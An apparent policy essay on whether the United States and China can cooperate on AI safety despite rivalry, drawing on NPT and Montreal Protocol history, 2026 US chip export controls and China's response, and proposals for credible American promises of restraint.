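Some critics would refuse even the safest of these topics because they think China uses any contact to collect technology. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* argues that China's civil nuclear industry grew in considerable part through the "systematic acquisition of foreign nuclear technology", and that officials put expansion ahead of safety. On this view, a list of permitted subjects offers little protection, because a visiting scientist learns from questions over dinner and from what hosts decline to discuss, and finds out which colleagues seem worth recruiting.

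Hecker's own history gives the critics some support. At a Washington banquet in 1979, Agnew chatted with a Chinese physicist without knowing that the man had led the experimental work on China's first bomb. Cooperation did not slow the Chinese weapons programme. In October 1994, the Chinese weapons academy tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur while Hecker's delegation was visiting the academy, and did not tell its guests. The Chinese had said that their remaining tests were meant to improve safety, but according to research by Hui Zhang of Harvard, which Hecker cites, this one helped China develop smaller, more advanced warheads, of the kind that later allowed it to fit several on one missile. A government can thus be sincere when it discusses safety with foreign scientists, even if the talks make its other work look more innocent than it is.

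But the Americans were gathering intelligence too. Agnew brought rock samples home from Lop Nur so that Los Alamos could better interpret the seismic signals of Chinese tests. Three of the five Americans who toured the site in 1990 worked in foreign intelligence analysis, and their hosts knew it. Hecker says the 1994 visit gave the United States more insight into the Chinese weapons establishment than it had ever had. The side that knows less about the other may gain more from contact. In AI, that could well be the United States, because the Chinese military keeps its work secret, even though Chinese companies publish many of their models.

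Hecker also credits cooperation with improving China's control of its nuclear materials. Five Chinese specialists had completed long visits to American laboratories by July 1994, and he says they and their colleagues laid the foundation of China's safeguards system. This is plausible, but China also grew much richer in those years and had its own reasons to guard its plutonium. Nobody has measured how much American help contributed to the improvement. The intelligence agencies had the same difficulty determining how much of China's weapons progress came from American secrets.

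Researchers could partly test whether AI safety material would strengthen a rival before anyone shares it. An American agency could give two teams of engineers the same open model, the same chips and three months to improve it. One team would also receive the safety material that officials were considering sending to China. If that team's model became much safer but barely more capable than the other team's, there would be little reason to fear that sharing the material would strengthen China. If the model also became much better at hacking or biology, officials should not share the material. Chinese officials could run the same trial on what they planned to send.

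The other government's conduct after such a trial would be better evidence of why it wanted to talk than the trial itself. If Chinese laboratories began to use a shared test, published poor results as well as good ones, and delayed a model because of the poor ones, it would be hard to argue that Beijing wanted only secrets or good publicity. If its delegates kept asking about chips and training methods, and no laboratory adopted the test within a year or two, the critics would have the stronger case. Chinese officials could likewise judge American motives by whether American companies used what their Chinese colleagues had taught them.

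## Can rules last when they leave one side behind?

Sharing safety knowledge would still leave the United States ahead in chips, and any limit on AI has to account for that lead. Chinese critics fear that safety rules would make it permanent. Some Americans fear that equal rules would erase it, because Chinese laboratories could catch up while American ones stood still.

Governments have accepted unequal rules for dangerous technology before. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members from having any. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 gave developing countries ten more years than rich ones to cut their use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Both agreements have lasted for decades. China joined the NPT as one of the five nuclear powers and the Montreal Protocol as a developing country.

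### The exchange in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT took effect in March 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other country can join only as a state without nuclear weapons.

Four articles set out the exchange. Article II commits the states without nuclear weapons not to make or acquire them. Article III requires those states to accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, to check that nobody diverts material from peaceful uses to weapons. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits all members to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.

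A state without nuclear weapons must declare all its nuclear material. Inspectors compare the operators' accounts with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The IAEA then drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, and most members have accepted it.

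The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires no inspections in the five nuclear-weapon states. Each has volunteered a list of civilian sites, from which the IAEA chooses a few to inspect. President Johnson made the American offer in December 1967, after West Germany and other industrial countries complained that inspections would burden their nuclear companies but not American ones. The offer made commercial competition a little fairer, but inspectors at an American power station learn nothing about American weapons.

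China tested its first bomb in October 1964, early enough to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It denounced the treaty as discriminatory for more than two decades, then joined in 1992 with all the privileges of that status. China has therefore never accepted the lesser status for nuclear weapons that its critics say AI rules would give it.

Countries without nuclear weapons accepted the unequal terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because their neighbours did too. The treaty bars Egypt and South Korea from having nuclear weapons, but it also bars most of the countries that might otherwise threaten them. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. American and Soviet pressure on allies also explains some of this restraint. China would gain less from a similar treaty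 on AI, because it most wants restraint from the United States, which the rules would leave ahead.

### Withdrawal and slow disarmament

Article X lets any member leave, "in exercising its national sovereignty", if extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The member judges this for itself and must give three months' notice.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples, and early the next year the IAEA demanded access to two undeclared sites. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended it one day before it took effect. A deal with Washington froze its plutonium programme in 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced on 10 January 2003 that it would leave the next day, on the grounds that it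 had already served all but one day of its notice. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The treaty's members have never agreed whether the withdrawal was valid.

Safeguards exposed North Korea's false account but could not keep the country in the treaty. An AI agreement that offered chips in return for inspections would carry a similar risk, because a government could collect the chips, leave, and keep them running.

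Countries without nuclear weapons complain more about Article VI, which sets no date for disarmament. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly through American and Russian cuts. But all five nuclear-weapon states are modernising their forces, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. The Pentagon estimates that China's stock grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

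Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the NPT, so unequal rules can survive a great deal of resentment. But the complaint about Article VI is a reason to avoid vague promises in an AI agreement. If Washington asked China to accept a lower limit now in return for equality "at an early date", Chinese negotiators would know that the same phrase had achieved little in the NPT.

### The ozone bargain

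Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once cooled most refrigerators and were used in insulating foam and spray cans. CFCs released in any country destroy the ozone that shields people and crops from ultraviolet light. Rich countries used most of the CFCs in the 1980s, while China and India expected hundreds of millions of families to buy their first refrigerator.

The Montreal Protocol originally required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. A developing country could delay each step for ten years as long as its annual use stayed below 0.3 kilograms a head. This limit was generous enough that China, with just over a billion people, could have used more than 300,000 tonnes a year, roughly as much as the United States was using.

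Countries that stayed outside the Montreal Protocol faced trade restrictions. From 1990 members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later restrictions covered CFC exports to non-members and products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by showing that it met the same limits as members.

China and India still refused to join, arguing that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay for new factories. At a meeting in London in June 1990, members agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones. They also created a fund of $160 million for the first three years, which would rise to $240 million if China and India joined. The United States had opposed the fund because it feared setting a precedent for climate change, but it dropped its opposition shortly before the meeting. China joined in June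 1991 and India a year later.

The fund pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Rich and developing countries each have seven seats on its committee, and a disputed decision needs a majority of both groups. The London amendment also recognised that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on receiving money and technology. A developing country that does not receive this help can notify the other members, who must consider the matter before they can begin proceedings against it. This gives latecomers some protection if richer members do not provide the help they promised.

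### CFC-11 from eastern China

China announced that it had ended almost all CFC production in 2007, more than two years early. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that someone was still making CFC-11, one of these chemicals. Since 2012, its concentration in the air had fallen only half as fast as in the previous decade. They calculated that annual world emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, although governments were reporting almost no production.

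Monitoring stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma helped scientists find much of the source. Readings at Jeju rose sharply when the wind came from certain parts of China. Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and their colleagues combined the readings with weather models to trace where the air had come from. In 2019 they reported that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mostly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This explained at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The two stations could not measure emissions from the rest of China well, and much of the world had no station close enough to locate the remainder.

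The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile interviewed Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies in ten provinces said they used CFC-11, largely because it was cheaper. Chinese officials argued that the illegal production they had found was too small to explain the rise, but they inspected more than a thousand companies, closed illegal plants and prosecuted offenders. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and emissions from eastern China returned to about their pre-2013 level.

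The violation went on for about five years before scientists published it, but nobody had to enter China to find it or prove that the government had approved it. Beijing could treat it as a crime by private companies, which probably made it easier to correct. An illegal AI training run releases no gas, so it couldn't be detected from abroad in the same way. But an AI agreement could still let a government report and punish a company's violation without admitting that it had broken its own promise.

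### Why restraint did not block development

The ozone bargain worked for China mainly because Chinese families wanted refrigerators and did not care which chemical was inside. The fund helped factories switch chemicals, and the country could then develop as fast as before. China's extra time to comply also had an end date, after which everyone would face the same ban. The NPT sets no date on which the status of a country without nuclear weapons will change.

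AI has no substitute, as CFCs did, if the danger comes from capability itself. A limit on how capable a model may be would take away what both governments want. Rules on how developers test and contain models are closer to the ban on CFCs, because a laboratory could follow them and still build a capable system. An agreement could give Chinese laboratories a later deadline for adopting these measures and help pay for them. But a later deadline would leave everyone exposed to a model escaping in the meantime, whereas ten years of extra CFC use did limited damage.

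The ozone case also bears on the American fear of losing a lead under equal rules. DuPont, the world's largest maker of CFCs, was among the companies best placed to sell the replacements, so banning CFCs for everyone did not erase its advantage. American laboratories with better safety methods might likewise do well under strict testing rules. A fixed ceiling on training, however, would change little in its first year, but Chinese laboratories would eventually reach it while American ones could not move beyond it. That fear is therefore much better founded for long-lasting ceilings than for common tests.

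### American chip rules in late 2026

Before November, Washington required a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A Chinese company could still rent computing from a foreign data centre that someone else owned. The Commerce Department released a rule on 16 November to close this gap, and it took effect three days later.

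The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to one site or several linked ones, and covers access through intermediaries. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later begins serving such customers. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips, according to TechCrunch figures in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 percent of their rated speed, that many chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule affects much more than frontier training.

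Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain licences. Officials will decide case by case, and systems that only recommend products or videos can qualify for an exemption, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, because Washington suspects smugglers move chips through these countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule repeals President Biden's unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exporting model weights.

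Washington has also allowed some sales. In December 2025 Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, and the Commerce Department set the terms in January. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), sales to China may not exceed half of Nvidia's sales of the chip for use in the United States, an American laboratory must test each shipment, and the United States charges a 25 percent tariff on chips that enter the country for export to China. By May officials had cleared about ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China remain banned.

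A country outside the ozone protocol could regain its trade by meeting the protocol's limits, but Chinese companies cannot escape these controls by operating safely. The November rule depends on where a company or its parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese laboratory with excellent safety practices faces the same restriction as a careless one. The cap on H200 sales likewise keeps Chinese purchases below American ones however safely the buyers behave. China's objection would be justified if Washington presented such controls as safety rules, but American officials mostly describe them as a way to protect national security and the American lead.

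### Beijing's response

Beijing had its own restrictions on the H200. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, approves each purchase, and ByteDance and Tencent were each allowed only about 10,000 chips on the mainland at first, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Financial Express reports that about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong in November. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then announced on 17 November, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping them.

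China's Foreign Ministry called the new rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Long-arm jurisdiction means one country enforcing its laws inside another. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, may now need Washington's permission to serve a Chinese customer. But Beijing claimed a similar power over foreign factories in its suspended rare-earth rules. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures to protect the country's "sovereignty, security and development interests", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

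A week later, Beijing chose not to use one of its strongest countermeasures. On 24 November it extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, this time until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, which chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out that general licensing and the ban on sales for American military use remain.

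The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held back new technology controls and China kept exporting minerals. Both governments have a reason for caution because each can hurt the other's industry, but their truce depends on short extensions and contains nothing about AI safety.

### Whether the controls slow China

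Chinese companies still need foreign chips for training. Most use Chinese chips to run finished models and Nvidia's to train new ones, according to a Financial Times report cited in Goel's *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing and that smuggling would supply another 7 percent. If the forecast is right and officials enforce the November rule well, the rule could remove a large share of the computing Chinese laboratories were counting on.

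A leaked transcript suggests that the loss would be hard to replace. In it, Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, tells investors that he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but received 16,000. He expects the shortage to last about three years. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine, but Tom's Hardware reports that the company repeatedly failed to train a model on Huawei chips and went back to Nvidia. Even an article in the state-run Global Times, Tao (2026), *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, acknowledges that tighter controls could partly constrain China's access to advanced computing.

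The controls also create customers for Chinese chipmakers. The day after the rule came out, shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6 percent, while shares in SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, rose by as much as 9 percent. Investors evidently expected the rule to hurt one industry and help the other. American officials had a similar worry in 2025 and, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, seem to have concluded that selling the H200 could slow China's push for independence.

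China's treatment of the H200 is evidence against that hope. When Washington offered the chips, Beijing limited purchases to protect its own manufacturers, and it had already barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. In 2015, seven years before the first broad American controls, Chinese leaders had set targets for making more of the country's chips at home. The controls have probably strengthened a policy that China would have followed anyway, and removing them is unlikely to end it.

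Both effects can therefore be real but come at different times. Controls reduce what Chinese laboratories can train in the next few years and help Chinese chipmakers afterwards. They have not stopped Chinese developers from approaching the American frontier, as Kimi K3 showed in July, though nobody knows how close those developers would be with unlimited chips. The early effect matters more to an American official who expects the decisive advances before 2030, while one who expects a longer contest should worry more about losing influence over China's chip supply.

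### A promise not to use the lead

The country that is behind may fear what the leader will do with its advantage more than it fears the gap itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reassure rivals who think AI may give it a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning lasting power to get its way over everyone else. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible. But if Chinese leaders believed it was coming and that Washington would use it to destroy their state, they might attack first. Reassuring them would therefore make the United States safer, and it could still keep its lead.

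One proposal is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Developers would train their models to refuse requests to help destroy another state. The government could add a public procedure for changing the rule and audits of any model from which someone had removed it. Patell and Guest would combine this with regular diplomacy, more congressional oversight of secret weapons programmes, and a stronger role for Congress in decisions to use force.

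A simple model shows why promises are hard to believe. The leader may be restrained or aggressive, and the rival does not know which. If the rival attacks first, each side loses *c*. If it waits and the leader turns on it, the rival loses a larger amount, *V*, and an aggressive leader gains *D*. A leader that breaks a public promise loses *m*, so an aggressive leader will keep the promise only if *m* is at least as large as *D*. If *D* is 100 and *m* is 20, an aggressive leader would make the promise, wait until it was strong enough, then break it and still gain 80.

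The leader cannot prove its good faith by spending money in advance. The money is gone whether or not the leader attacks later, so an aggressive leader will also spend it to keep its rival quiet.

Real rivals are less certain, which can make reassurance easier. Suppose Chinese leaders rate the harm from war at 20 and the harm from American domination at 100, so that attacking makes sense only if the chance of domination is above 20 percent. They might put the chance that AI can give a decisive advantage at 50 percent, the chance that the United States gets it first at 60 percent, and the chance that Washington would then use it against them at 80 percent. Multiplied together, these give a 24 percent chance of domination. If American reassurance lowered only the last figure, to 50 percent, the total would fall to 15 percent and waiting would become the better choice, even though Beijing still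 thought Washington as likely as not to break its promise.

### Whether Beijing could believe it

Chinese officials could ask a public American model to plan an attack on China's government and see whether it refused. They would learn little about the models that matter most, because the test would not show whether the military's version had the same rule against helping, whether anyone had removed the rule by retraining, or whether a secret model existed. Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to drop such a rule at little expense. Even a model that kept the rule could help build a successor without it, or invent something with peaceful uses that military officers later turned into a weapon.

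American intentions could change as well. A president might make the promise sincerely and leave office before the advantage arrived, and Patell and Guest note that power may change what leaders want. Ukraine's experience is discouraging. In December 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and borders as it joined the NPT and gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory. The promise carried no automatic penalty for breaking it, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

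Someone would also have to define sovereignty for the model. Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, so it could argue that a model broke the rule by helping Taiwan plan its defence. The American government would never accept that reading, and its intelligence agencies would not accept a model that refused all spying on China. The two governments might agree on a narrower rule against helping to destroy another country's government or disarm it by surprise, which is close to what Patell and Guest mean by restraint.

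A stronger promise would put something valuable at risk. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, agreeing that the host could seize or destroy them if Washington attacked a rival. Chinese companies that rent computing abroad already depend on others in this way, because Washington can pressure their hosts to cut them off. But only an enormous penalty would deter a country that expected to dominate the world, and Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to such an arrangement today.

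A rule in a model's specification would not be enough to reassure Beijing, though it might help slightly. Chinese officials would weigh it against Washington's talk of "global dominance" and the chip rules, which they can observe directly.

### What would settle the question

Researchers could use the February deadline for overseas data centres to measure the effect of the controls. They could compare Chinese laboratories that had rented much of their computing abroad with similar ones that trained mostly at home. If the first group fell behind over the following year, the controls would be slowing China. If both groups kept pace with American laboratories, either the controls would not be working or computing would matter less than supporters of the controls think. The best measure of self-reliance is the number of leading Chinese models trained entirely on Chinese chips.

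Washington could propose common tests for dangerous models, with chip licences that became easier to get as Chinese laboratories passed inspections, and a fixed date for ending any remaining difference in the safety rules. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose such trades, but a concrete offer would show more about the two fears. If Beijing rejected an offer that included both chips and a date, it would be hard to believe that it objected only to being left behind. If Washington would not name any conditions for easing its controls, Chinese critics would have good reason to think that it wanted the gap to be permanent.

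Unofficial talks could test whether a promise of American restraint would reassure China. Retired Chinese officers and officials could estimate how likely the United States would be to use a decisive advantage against China, then estimate again after studying a proposed model rule, a law giving Congress more control, and a plan to keep American chips abroad. They would not speak for Xi, and they might understate their trust to win larger concessions. But if even their estimates did not change, Washington would have little reason to expect the promise to reassure the people in power.
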